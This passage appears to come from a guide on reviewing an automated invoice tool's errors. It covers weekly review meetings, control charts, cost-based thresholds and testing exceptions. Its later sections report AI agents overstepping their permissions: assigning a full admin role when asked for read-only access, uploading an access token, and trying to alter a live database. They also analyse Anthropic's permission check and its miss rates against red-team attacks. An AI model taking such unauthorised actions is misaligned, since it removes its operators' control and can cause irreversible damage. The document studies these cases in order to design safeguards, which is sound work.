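The accounts team now knows who could fix each group of wrong holds, but nobody has agreed to fix anything. At a weekly meeting, those people go through the log together and assign each fix to one of them. Technology companies have run meetings like this for years, though mostly about outages rather than small errors.

### What AWS, GitLab and security teams do

AWS's *The Wheel* describes a two-hour weekly meeting that Amazon's cloud business had already held for over ten years. Senior leaders, the general managers of every service and many engineers attend. They used to review every team's figures each week, but that became impossible as the number of services passed 100. AWS now divides the meeting into 15-minute slots. Attendees use some slots to examine one event closely, but in most, a software wheel of fortune picks a team to present its performance charts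 and answer questions.

AWS wanted every team to be ready every week, so it did not use a rota, although a rota would also have covered every team. Only eight slots fit into two hours, so with 100 services a team presents about once every three months at most, but it still has to prepare every week.

Teams therefore hold their own reviews first. *How AWS SDM Dive Deep (6)*, an account by a manager who worked on AWS's encryption key service, describes one. The engineer on call goes through every alarm that required attention that week, and a second engineer presents oddities that didn't set off an alarm. Managers then ask why an alarm went off if nobody had to do anything, and whether to adjust its threshold. Such an alarm is a false positive, though the account doesn't use the term.

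In 2018, the production team at GitLab, which makes software for developers, held a 30-minute weekly handover between on-call shifts, working from a generated report on the previous seven days (GitLab, 2018). The company now has two weekly meetings. One, described in GitLab's *Incident Review*, is a working session on every incident in the two highest severity levels, including those still under investigation. Any engineer may come, and the team that owns the broken service is expected to send someone. In the other, described in GitLab's *Operational Excellence*, engineering leaders check the health of the company's systems and discuss two incidents in depth. GitLab added the working session to its public handbook only in August 2026, so there is little record yet to judge it by.

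GitLab's severity threshold would exclude all 160 of the invoice company's wrong holds. Security teams' weekly reviews of their noisiest detection rules are a closer equivalent. *Alert Tuning SOP*, a 2026 procedure template for such teams, has analysts take turns to list the ten worst rules each week. For each rule, the analyst gives the number of real alerts, the number of false ones and the daily volume, and proposes to tune it, disable it or keep it. Under the template, a rule needs tuning when more than 30% of its alerts are false. This share, which the template mislabels the "false positive rate", is 80% for the invoice tool. The template is not evidence that the practice it recommends works.

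### An agenda for the invoice company

The invoice company has one tool and six classes of wrong hold, so an hour a week should be enough.

| Minutes | Item |
|---|---|
| 10 | Check the actions agreed last week |
| 10 | Look at the counts, costs and charts for each class |
| 20 | Read about six cases in full |
| 20 | Decide what to change, and who will do it by when |

Software should prepare the figures. Shawn Burke, an engineer who has led such reviews at Microsoft, Uber and the finance company SoFi, ran a script every Monday morning to produce the report. In *Operational Excellence (OpEx) Reviews* (2026), a podcast episode from Cortex, which sells software for engineering teams, he warns that the whole process fails if people have to compile the numbers by hand. The invoice company's report would list the week's holds by class, the clerks' time, the audit results and any unfinished actions.

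Advice on who should attend varies. *Incident reviews*, a guide from the software company incident.io, recommends limiting attendance to people who were directly involved or can add something useful, because people find it harder to speak openly in front of a large audience. PagerDuty, which also sells incident software, recommends inviting anyone who is interested. A small group suits the accounts team better, since its cases will include clerks' mistakes. The group needs a clerk who clears holds, an auditor, the person who maintains the supplier file, someone from the tool's engineering team or vendor, and the accounts manager, who can approve changes. Whoever runs the log can chair the meeting and send the notes to everyone else.

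Ranking the classes by count alone would give the group the wrong priorities. The clearing times in this table are invented, but differences of this size are plausible.

| Class | Holds | Minutes to clear each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated supplier records | 40 | 15 | 10.0 |
| Undetermined | 10 | 24 | 4.0 |
| One-off purchases | 50 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Faulty logic | 20 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Combined charges | 15 | 8 | 2.0 |
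| Annual bills | 25 | 4 | 1.7 |

One-off purchases are the largest class, but a clerk can clear one by looking up the approval. Outdated records take up nearly half of the 22 hours because the clerk has to telephone the supplier. Undetermined holds are the fewest but take the second-most time. A fuller ranking would also count late payments, which would probably put outdated records further ahead.

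Misses need a separate ranking. At £25 an hour, all 22 hours cost about £550, while one forged invoice for £6,200 would cost the company eleven times as much. The group should therefore read in full every bad invoice that the tool passed and the auditors caught, usually two a week, and any release that a second reviewer reversed. It can fill the remaining places with random cases from the costliest class. If clerks chose these cases, they would tend to bring the most annoying ones, which may not be typical.

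Reading a case in full means looking at the original invoice, what the tool reported and what the clerk did. The aim is a remedy that applies beyond that one invoice. GitLab tells its reviewers to match each action to the type of cause. If a faulty code change caused an incident, the review is not finished until some action makes a similar fault less likely to get through again. Slow detection counts as a separate cause and needs its own action. If a supplier's bank details were out of date, correcting the record would release the invoice, but somebody also has to find out why the supplier's notice never reached the file.

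The group can then repair the data, change the policy, ask for more evidence or make no change. *Alert Tuning SOP* requires more senior approval for riskier changes. A colleague can approve an exception for one named source, the team lead must approve a new threshold, and only a manager can approve disabling a rule, which also requires a written justification. The accounts manager should approve a policy change only after staff have tested it on old cases.

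Every action needs an owner. At GitLab, the team that owns a service is always responsible for reviewing its failures, and if a service has no owner, the team that knows it best does the review. Nobody can close a review until a "Bar Raiser", an experienced colleague who asks hard questions, has approved it and every action has been assigned to a team. GitLab expects this within five working days of the end of the incident. The invoice company needs only a short entry in the notes, such as "The supplier-file manager will enter the backlog of bank changes by Friday. Holds from outdated records should fall below 21 a week."

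Next week's meeting opens with that line. Checking only that the manager entered the changes would not be enough, because the holds may have continued for another reason. In *Alert Tuning SOP*, analysts compare the figures from before and after a change once seven days have passed. False positives should fall and the number of real alerts should stay about the same. The comparison is sensible, but a week is often too short for it. A rule that catches two bad invoices in an average week will catch none in about one week in seven by chance, so a zero after the change may not be due to the change. The template also requires that there be no missed detections, which only an audit sample could confirm.

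### Why a week, and when to use another interval

A weekly review suits the accounts team partly because weekly counts vary less than daily ones. The tool wrongly holds 32 invoices on a typical day, and chance alone moves that figure by about 18%. The weekly total of 160 typically moves by 8%. Each week also includes one of each weekday, so a heavy Monday doesn't look like a new problem. After a week, clerks can still remember most of the cases, and even a company that deletes its full records after 30 days will still have the records it needs. A monthly review would give steadier figures, but a broken duplicate rule would wrongly hold another 60 invoices in the meantime.

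Some errors can't wait until the next meeting. GitLab's *Incident Management* requires immediate attention for anything that disrupts its service or may do so. The accounts team should also respond immediately when it discovers that it has paid a forged invoice or that an AI agent has deleted or changed something it shouldn't have. The bank may still be able to recover money paid on a forged invoice. A sudden increase in wrong holds needs a same-day response too. With a mean of 32 a day, a count of 49 or more is very unlikely to happen by chance, and the usual cause would be a fault that will keep producing wrong holds until someone fixes it.

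Other questions need more than a week's data. The auditors find only about two misses a week, so the group should pool them and review recall every two or three months. GitLab's weekly meeting covers that week's incidents and urgent problems, according to its *Infrastructure Platforms SaaS Health Review*. Attendees see the number of unfinished preventive actions but don't discuss the backlog. Monthly and quarterly meetings cover trends in incidents and in how well each group completes its actions. *Alert Tuning SOP* adds a monthly review of how well the rules work and a quarterly audit of every rule, including those that fire too rarely to appear in a weekly top ten.

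### Telling a change from noise

The weekly count of false positives goes up and down even when nothing has changed, so a team that investigates every rise will waste much of its hour-long meeting. Suppose the tool wrongly holds 181 invoices this week, 21 more than average. Someone will ask what went wrong, and someone else will probably suggest an answer, even if the rise is only normal variation.

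A control chart helps the group decide which rises to investigate. It is a line graph of the weekly counts with a centre line at the mean and a limit on either side. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) distinguishes common cause variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, from special cause variation, which means something specific has changed. A count outside the limits suggests special cause variation, while a count between them is consistent with common cause variation.

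The usual limits are three standard deviations from the mean. For counts of separate events, statisticians often assume a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the resulting formula:

limits = mean ± 3 × √mean

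For 160 wrong holds a week, the square root is about 12.6 and the limits are about 122 and 198. A count of 181 is well inside them, so the group should move on.

| Count | Weekly mean | Lower limit | Upper limit | Rise needed for a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong holds | 160 | 122 | 198 | 24% |
| Outdated supplier records | 40 | 21 | 59 | 47% |
| Faulty logic | 20 | 7 | 33 | 67% |
| Undetermined | 10 | 1 | 19 | 95% |

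The smaller a class is, the larger the percentage change needed before it shows on the chart. The undetermined class must nearly double. When misses average two a week, the lower limit is below zero, so even a week with no misses can't count as an improvement. For events this rare, JMP's *Control Charts for Attribute Data*, a guide from a statistical software maker, suggests plotting the time between events instead.

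Limits this wide are meant to prevent false alarms. Maghsoodloo, in *SPC or On Line QC*, puts the rate at about 27 in 10,000 points when the data follow a normal distribution, or about one false alarm every seven years on a weekly chart. But wide limits also make the chart slow to detect real changes. If wrong holds from outdated records rose from 40 to 50 a week and stayed there, the count would cross the upper limit of 59 in only about one week in nine. Anhøj and colleagues warn that such charts are weak at detecting small or gradual shifts.

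The group can catch such a shift sooner by also looking for runs. Eight counts in a row above the mean suggest a shift even if none of them crosses the limit, because this would happen by chance only about once in 250 sets of eight weeks. More rules of this kind would produce more false alarms, so one is probably enough.

The limits also depend on a good estimate of the mean, and Anhøj and colleagues consider them less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 observations. A new log therefore needs about five months of weekly counts. Until then, the group can use provisional limits and be slower to act on them. It should start a new baseline after a successful repair or a change in the definition of a class, because the old mean describes the earlier process.

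Changes in volume can cause false signals too. If 12,000 invoices arrive in a December week instead of 10,000, the same tool will wrongly hold about 192, and the count will exceed the usual upper limit of 198 in about one such week in three. The group should plot wrong holds per 1,000 invoices and adjust the limits to the number of invoices. For that December week, the limits would be equivalent to about 150 and 234 holds.

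Anhøj and colleagues use data from a Danish clinic for children with diabetes to show why control limits should account for the number of patients. In April 2020, the first month of Denmark's Covid lockdown, the clinic saw far fewer children than usual, and averages of small groups vary more. On a chart that ignored patient numbers, that month's average blood sugar was high enough to suggest a special cause, but it was within the limits once they were adjusted for the number of patients.

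### When errors come in clusters

The Poisson formula works only if one error doesn't make another more likely. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts* lists this independence among the conditions for using it. Wrong holds from outdated records probably break that condition. A supplier whose bank details are out of date in the records may send several invoices in one week, and the tool will hold them all.

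Suppose that in an average week, ten outdated records each cause four wrong holds. The mean is still 40, but each extra bad record adds four holds at once. This doubles the standard deviation from 6.3 to 12.6, so the proper limits are about 2 and 78. If the group kept using 21 and 59, it would get a false signal about one week in seven and would soon stop trusting the chart.

Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning the data vary more than the assumed distribution allows. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes a correction by the statistician Laney, who widened the limits according to how much the data actually varied.

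A simpler method is the individuals chart, which doesn't assume a Poisson distribution. Each limit is 2.66 times the average week-to-week change from the mean, treating decreases as positive. If the total number of wrong holds changes by 14 from week to week on average, the limits are 160 ± 37, almost the same as before. If it changes by 25, the limits are about 94 and 226, and the errors are probably clustering.

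The accounts team could also count outdated records instead of the holds they cause. Outdated records are more likely than holds to be independent of each other, and they are what someone has to fix. The number of holds is still useful for estimating cost, so the report should give both counts.

### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Amazon holds a weekly meeting, This Week in Stores Tech, to review the performance of its shopping website. The meeting made the news in March 2026, just after the site had several outages, because of how a document prepared for it classified some failures.

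NDTV, retelling a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes two incidents at Amazon. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was reportedly one of the triggers. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

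The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the newspaper saw a briefing note before the meeting on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper later saw two versions of the meeting document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

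Amazon disputed much of this in a public statement. It said the meeting had reviewed a few unrelated outages from a single week, that only one had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In the case that involved AI tools, Amazon said, an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, and said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

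The two accounts of AI's role are partly about different things. The draft reportedly described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's count covers one week. The accounts also use different categories. A change that an engineer makes by hand on an AI tool's bad advice is AI-assisted but doesn't involve AI-written code. The newsletter Last Week in AWS was sarcastic about that distinction. The accounts directly conflict on the approval rule. Amazon may have proposed the rule and then dropped it, but neither account confirms this.

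Amazon reportedly tightened its rules based on how critical a system was, whether or not an engineer had used AI. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, a temporary reset covered about 335 of the systems most critical to customers. NDTV reports that engineers had to document a change, pass automated checks and get two people to review it.

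The choice of class therefore affected what Amazon would fix and who would have to do it.

| Class | Likely remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted change | Senior approval when an engineer uses AI | Engineers who use AI tools, and their seniors |
| Outdated documentation | Correct the wiki | Whoever maintains the wiki |
| Weak safeguards on critical systems | Two reviewers and automatic checks for every change | Everyone who changes those systems |

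The 5 March outage led to about 50 times as many lost orders as the one on 2 March. A rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered it only if the engineer had used AI, but the broader rule covers it either way. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* also mentions other causes in the internal documents, including bypassed authorisation and corrupted data. On the published facts, weak safeguards look like a more useful class than AI assistance.

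Dropping AI from the record altogether would still be a mistake. AI tools let engineers produce more changes, and reviewers may not keep up. Amazon also sells AI coding tools, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer another explanation. A separate yes-or-no field for AI involvement would keep that information, but Amazon would need to fill it in for every change, including those that caused no trouble. Finding AI involvement in 70% of failures would be unremarkable if AI had helped with 70% of all changes, but a strong reason to look more closely if it had helped with only 30%.

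An accounts team can have the same argument on a smaller scale, such as when the vendor wants to reclassify an entry from "faulty logic" to "unusual but permitted". The chair can let people challenge an entry's class before the meeting, as long as the log records who changed it and why.

### When the meeting becomes a ritual

People who have sat through many weekly reviews may object that the meetings become a routine in which someone reads out the figures and nothing changes. If so, an emailed report would do the same job in less time.

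Aleks Rudzitis, an engineer who has worked at AWS and the payments company Stripe, accepts part of the objection in Cortex's *Your Ops Review is Theater, and That's the Point* (2026). Rudzitis argues that the meeting has no authority of its own and only works if people with authority attend and use it. Without them, it is a status update that nobody has to act on. But people react differently when a leader asks in person how their service is doing, and a review that becomes an email soon goes unread. Burke warns that without the right leader in the room, people forget the agreed actions by the next morning, and recommends checking the same result every week.

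Having leaders present can also make people afraid. The AWS manager wrote that teams review their own figures beforehand to avoid being "humiliated" in the company-wide meeting. That fear may make teams prepare very well, but it could also lead clerks in an accounts team to stop logging their mistakes. GitLab tries to prevent this by asking why an incident happened rather than who was at fault. Rudzitis adds that leaders quickly lose a team's support if they imply that the acceptable number of failures is zero.

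This evidence is all experience and opinion, some of it from a company with software to sell, and none of it measures whether a weekly meeting reduces errors. The invoice company can use its notes to check whether its own meeting works. If after three months most of the agreed actions are complete and at least one costly class has fallen below its lower limit, the meeting is worth the hour. If owners keep postponing their actions, the accounts manager may need to give them time for the work or bring in someone more senior. If the group finishes its actions but the classes don't shrink, it is probably fixing the wrong causes and should spend more of the hour reading cases.

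## Using the log to change thresholds, exceptions and permissions

Once the weekly group has picked a class of errors to work on, it has to decide what to change. Moving the threshold takes seconds, but it affects every invoice the tool scores. The table lists eight kinds of change, roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Change | When it fits | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data | The tool relied on an outdated record | Enter the backlog of bank changes |
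| Add an exception | The tool keeps flagging one kind of permitted case | Stop holding annual bills that match last year's |
| Move the threshold | Errors have many causes, and one kind costs far more than the other | Hold invoices that score above 0.60 instead of 0.75 |
| Rewrite the rule or instructions | The tool applies the wrong test | Compare invoice numbers as well as amounts |
| Restrict permissions | The tool does things nobody authorised | Let it hold payments but not edit supplier records |
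| Require sign-off | Errors are rare but hard to undo | Have a manager approve every change of bank details |
| Retrain the model | The tool misses a pattern that nobody can write down as a rule | Train it on a new style of forgery |
| Withdraw the tool | It costs more than it saves, or nobody can measure its misses | Go back to manual checks for one type of invoice |

The group should usually try the narrowest change that deals with the cause. Undetermined holds don't appear in the table because somebody has to find their cause first.

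Permissions matter most for tools that take actions. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check stopped it. An agent without permission to assign that role can't make this mistake, however it interprets the request.

Permissions can also change with the evidence. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google does this with AI agents that respond to faults in its services. An agent starts by proposing repairs for a person to approve. It may act alone only on specific, well-defined problems, and only after sustained success when tested against answers that human experts have verified. If conditions look risky when it tries to act, the system sends the request to a person. Engineers can also pause every agent or revoke all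 permissions to act alone at once. The paper doesn't report how often the agents make mistakes, so it is better evidence of how to arrange permissions than of how well the arrangement works.

Sign-off works only if people read what they are signing. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Part of the gap arises because most prompts concern safe commands, but people probably also think harder about one plan than about the fiftieth prompt. A manager who has to approve five changes of bank details a week may read them all, but is unlikely to do so with 200.

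Retraining is often unnecessary if the only aim is to change the balance between false positives and misses. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) found that the common practice of changing the mix of good and bad examples in the training data made little difference to two standard kinds of model, and recommended training on the data as they are and adjusting the decision afterwards. Those models are much simpler than today's, but moving a threshold still takes less work to try and is easier to reverse. A failure log is also poor training data by itself. It holds thousands of false positives and few misses, and a model trained on it would learn the reviewers' mistakes from any wrong dismissals, like those of the flags on Anthropic's training environments.

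### Where to set the threshold

People who clear 160 wrong holds a week will want a higher threshold. Whether to raise it depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose that holding a good invoice costs £20 on average: about £3.50 for a clerk's time, and the rest for late-payment charges and some damage to relations with the supplier. Paying a bad invoice costs £2,000 on average, after the company recovers what it can.

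Let *p* be the probability that an invoice is bad, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a miss. Holding the invoice has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, because the hold is a mistake only if the invoice is good. Paying it has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. The company should hold the invoice when paying would cost more:

*p* × c_FN > (1 − *p*) × c_FP

Rearranging gives the threshold:

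*p* > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN) = 20 ÷ 2,020 = 0.99%

The company should therefore hold an invoice that is 98% likely to be good. Elkan similarly argues that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* notes that software for sorting cases into two groups often uses a 50% threshold by default. This formula gives 50% only if both errors cost the same.

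The formula assumes that a correct hold always prevents the loss. In the earlier example, clerks wrongly released eight of the 48 bad invoices that the tool had held, so holding a bad invoice saves about £1,670 on average rather than £2,000, and the threshold rises to about 1.2%. Invoice size affects the threshold much more. If a miss costs the full amount, the threshold is 17% for a £100 invoice and 0.1% for a £20,000 one, so with a single threshold the tool will hold too many small invoices and too few large ones.

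The tool's scores can't be compared directly with these thresholds, which are probabilities. Every invoice the tool holds scores above 0.75, yet only 20% of them are bad. To convert scores to probabilities, the team can group past invoices by score and calculate the share of bad ones in each group, using the clerks' reviews for held invoices and audit samples for the rest. The invented figures below divide the estimated 49 weekly misses among three score ranges.

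| Score | Invoices a week | Bad | Share bad | Weekly saving from holding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 (held now) | 200 | 40 | 20% | £76,800 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 400 | 16 | 4% | £24,320 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 1,200 | 15 | 1.25% | £6,300 |
| Below 0.40 | 8,200 | 18 | 0.2% | −£127,640 |

On these figures, the tool should hold more invoices, even though 80% of its holds are already wrong. Raising the threshold until it held only 100 a week, as in the earlier example, would save £1,700 on false positives but lose £30,000 by letting through 15 more bad invoices.

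In theory the company should hold everything above 0.40, but that would add 1,600 holds a week, and tired clerks would catch fewer forgeries. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 gives about 80% of the extra saving with a quarter of the extra holds. Even that would take clerks more than 50 extra hours a week, so the manager has to find the staff first.

The team should also check the 4% before relying on it. If auditors examined 200 invoices from that range and found eight bad ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.7% to 7.7%. The whole interval is above 1.2%, so the team could act on the estimate.

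The right threshold score changes when bad invoices become more or less common. If they double in number but otherwise look the same, the odds that any given invoice is bad roughly double. Elkan derives the exact adjustment. In a range of scores where 0.6% of invoices were bad, about 1.2% would now be bad, which would move that range from clearly safe to borderline even though nobody had changed the tool.

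### Testing an exception

An exception can release bad invoices, even though it seems safer than a new threshold because it covers only one kind of case. Suppose the team drafts an exception for the 90 holds a week that turn out to be unusual but permitted: "Do not hold an existing supplier's invoice only because its amount or date is unusual." When the team replays last week's 200 holds under this rule, it releases all 90 permitted invoices, but also two of the 40 bad ones, which were forgeries that the tool had held only for their unusual amounts.

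- Saving: 90 × £20 = £1,800 a week
- Loss: 2 × £2,000 = £4,000 a week

The exception fails because it would cost the company £2,200 a week. It also fails the threshold rule, since two bad invoices out of 92 is 2.2%, well above 1%.

One week is weak evidence, though. Even if the exception released bad invoices at its break-even rate of 0.9 a week, chance would produce two or more in nearly one week in four. Replaying eight weeks of invoices would settle the question. The break-even total for that period is about seven bad invoices, so if the exception released 16, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

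Besides counting costs, a reviewer can apply two checks from Thread, a maker of software for IT support companies. The first is whether the harmless alerts had the same documented explanation each time. Thread describes ten alerts with ten different explanations as "ten investigations that happened to end well". The second is whether that kind of alert has ever been right, and if it has, Thread advises against a blanket exception. The draft exception fails both checks, because the 90 invoices have three different explanations and the group includes forgeries.

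A narrower version might cover only the 25 annual bills. The tool would stop holding a bill for its unusual amount if the supplier had charged within 10% of that amount a year earlier and the bank account was the same. This would save only £500 a week, but a forger would gain nothing from an invoice that pays the real supplier's account. By the rule of three, the team would need to see about 300 such bills, or 12 weeks' worth, without a bad one to be confident that fewer than 1% are bad.

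The exception should also turn off only the check that caused the false positives. The tool should still hold an annual bill if it is a duplicate. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, a guide to writing custom rules for its fraud detection tool, warns that a rule allowing a payment overrides all the others. It suggests adding a condition so that payments with the highest risk scores stay blocked.

Narrow exceptions are easy to get wrong. Microsoft recommends combining conditions, so that an exception applies only when a particular user logs in from a particular address. But its sample code keeps an alert only if both the address and the user are different, so it drops every alert from that address and every alert about that user. Changing "and" to "or" in the code would fix this. A team that tested the code only on its false positives would see them all disappear and conclude that it worked.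 The test also needs a case that should still raise an alert, such as the same user at another address. Thread recommends trying such a case after every change.

People who are tired of interruptions tend to write broad exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run shell commands (text instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any such command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad.

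### A procedure for making changes

The same six steps suit most changes to a tool's policy.

1. Write down the expected effect, and what would count as failure, before making the change.
2. Replay the regression set under the new policy.
3. Test the change on recent cases that nobody used to design it.
4. Run it first without any effect on real cases, then on a small share of them.
5. Set an expiry date.
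6. Keep checking some of the cases that the tool no longer flags.

For the annual bills, the first step might read: "Wrong holds on annual bills should fall from 25 a week to fewer than five, and the exception should release no bad invoices." Without a prediction, people can call almost any result a success. Changing one thing at a time also helps. In a separate guide, Stripe advises keeping rules few enough to test each one separately, because one rule may work only while another is filtering something out.

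The regression set is the logged cases that staff replay after every change to check that old errors have not returned. It should contain good invoices that the tool once held and bad ones that it must hold. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* tells teams to ask after each incident why existing tests didn't find the problem, and to add a test if there was none. An accounts team can do the same whenever an auditor finds a miss. The new case should represent the cause of the error, because in Wu's repairs to an automated assistant, failures came back after repairs that dealt only with the trigger.

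Google replays recent incidents every night to test its agents and decide whether to release new versions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that a repair counts as correct only if it matches the verified answer exactly, down to the specific program and version, so a vague suggestion to undo the last change gets no credit. An invoice tool needs similarly strict grading. If it holds a forged invoice but labels it a duplicate, the hold is correct but the reason is wrong, and the tool may miss the next forgery.

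Replaying old cases is quick, but it can't show how a change will work on new ones. In a shadow test, the software records what the new rule would have done with new cases while the old policy stays in force. *Upgrade to Pro*, a guide from the payments company Checkout.com, says a simulation on past payments usually takes minutes, while a shadow test takes between 24 hours and three months. Shadow tests work well for exceptions because clerks still review the invoices the exception would have released, so the team learns whether they were good. A shadow test of a lower threshold is less informative because nobody reviews the extra invoices it would flag unless auditors sample them.

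Stripe lets a business apply a rule to none of the matching payments, then to 5%, then to more. It treats every attempt at the same transaction alike. The invoice company should do the same with each invoice, or a forger could send the same one repeatedly until it fell in the share that the tool released.

When an exception expires, somebody has to decide whether it is still worth having. Microsoft Sentinel's default of 24 hours suits maintenance work, but the annual bills would need about three months. Renewal should require a test on the latest cases. Stripe suggests removing rules that no longer match any payments and rules that allow payments customers often dispute. Stripe shows rule changes for only 180 days, so a business that wants to compare this year's results with last year's has to keep its own record.

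The sixth step is the easiest to forget, because clerks no longer review the invoices that an exception releases. The weekly count of bad invoices caught won't reveal a small loss. It averages 40 and typically varies by about six, so a fall of two would look like normal variation. The company could keep holding a random one in five of the invoices that an exception would release. With the failed exception for all 90, this would have caught a bad invoice about every two and a half weeks.

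### Overfitting to the log

A change can fit the logged errors well and still fail on new ones, which statisticians call overfitting. Suppose the team exempts every supplier whose invoice the tool wrongly held last week. If the team reran the tool on last week's invoices, it would wrongly hold none of them. But next week's wrong holds would mostly involve other suppliers, and the company would have stopped screening a long list of them for no lasting benefit.

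Trying many candidates on the same data has a similar effect. Suppose the team drafts 20 exceptions, each of which would release one bad invoice a week on average. In a replay of a single week, about seven of the 20 would release none by chance. If the team picks one of those seven, it will expect to lose nothing but will lose £2,000 a week on average.

Testing on unseen cases guards against both problems. The team could design a change using weeks 1 to 8 of the log and test it on weeks 9 to 12. Splitting by date is safer than splitting at random, because a random split would put invoices from the same supplier on both sides and make the test too easy. If the change fails and the team revises it to suit weeks 9 to 12, those weeks are no longer unseen, and the next version needs to be tested on newer cases.

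It also helps if the person who designs the change doesn't choose the test cases. Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply this to AI agents that write software by having one agent write the code and another set the tests. Even a perfect test on past cases has a limit, because forgers respond to the policy. Once they learn that the company pays annual bills without further checks, they will try to imitate those bills.

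### Anthropic's permission check

Anthropic used a log of its agents' errors to decide how much freedom to give them. Besides the deleted branches and the misidentified job, the log records that one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another tried to alter a live database. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which automatically checks such actions.

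The 52 overeager actions in the company's test came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because an agent has to try something dangerous during real work, and somebody has to notice and label it. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

Anthropic compared a strict version of the check with the more lenient one it released.

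| | Strict version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The 17% probably means nine misses, so few that the interval mentioned earlier is wide, from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% corresponds to three or four misses and may be an average of several runs, because no whole number of cases out of 52 gives that figure. The released version therefore missed about five or six more of the same 52 actions.

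Whether that is a good trade depends on how common overeager actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one in 1,000 actions is overeager, the released version would make about 810 fewer wrong blocks per 10,000 actions and miss about one more overeager action. At that rate, it is the better choice if a miss does less harm than about 780 wrong blocks. If the retry after each wrong block takes a minute, that is 13 hours of work. Restoring a few deleted branches would take much less time, but losing a live database could do far more harm.

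A single policy is therefore unlikely to suit every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers rely on). It considers the check a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

Anthropic also tried rewriting the check's instructions to reduce the misses, but every version it tried did more harm than good. Rewriting instructions can change a model's decisions on cases unrelated to the error, so there is good reason to replay the whole regression set after changing even one sentence.

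In August, Anthropic published further results and announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. In the study of paid testers, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they stopped. The commands were plainly dangerous, so the 89% rate may not hold for subtler overeager actions. Auto mode also had the lower rate of serious harm in flagged sessions, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

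The tests with Apollo Research are the best evidence that a change to the check worked on unseen cases. Across the attacks that Apollo shared and those it held back, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That average includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied, so it probably overstates the improvement on unseen cases. If the miss rate for the held-back attacks also started at 12%, catching half of the attacks previously missed and missing 2% of those previously caught would bring it to just under 8%, still a clear improvement.

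The August results don't include a repeat of the test on the 52 real cases, so they don't show whether the 17% miss rate has fallen. In March, Anthropic said it would continue to expand that set. With 200 cases and the same miss rate, the interval would narrow to about 12% to 23%. Meanwhile, the permission has widened in stages. Auto mode became the default for some plans in August, while large organisations had more time to review it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in default for recent versions of Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

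### How AWS passes lessons to other teams

A policy change normally protects only the team that makes it. If the accounts team finds that nobody was updating the supplier file, the payroll team may have the same problem with its staff records and not know it.

After a significant failure at AWS, the team responsible writes an analysis called a Correction of Errors, even if customers noticed nothing. AWS's *Correction of Error (COE)* calls for the root cause, the supporting data, the lessons and the corrective actions. Other teams also review the analysis, and the failures with the greatest impact are discussed in operational meetings. The corrective actions are meant to stop the same failure from recurring in the same service.

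AWS's *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2022) describes a second process, in which the company turns lessons from these analyses into questions with guidance attached. Other teams use the questions to assess their own services.

AWS's *Creating ORR guidance from an incident* uses the example of an engineer who gives some servers extra permissions by hand but doesn't add them to the template that defines the system. Months later, a colleague updates the system from the template, which removes the permissions, and database queries start to fail. Restoring the previous template doesn't help, because it never included the permissions either. Testing had missed the problem because the test system had much broader permissions than the live one.

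The narrow repair is to add the missing permissions to the template. Other teams face the broader question of how to make sure template updates don't harm customers. The guidance recommends checking for changes made outside the template, previewing each update and testing on a copy that matches the live system. It also links to the original analysis so engineers can see what went wrong.

A list like this could easily grow too long for anyone to read. According to *The ORR tool*, AWS includes only risks critical enough to stop a launch. It suggests drawing questions from past incidents, near misses and failures that a team fears but has not yet had. AWS's *OPS07-BP02 Ensure a consistent review of operational readiness* recommends thirty items or fewer for a first version.

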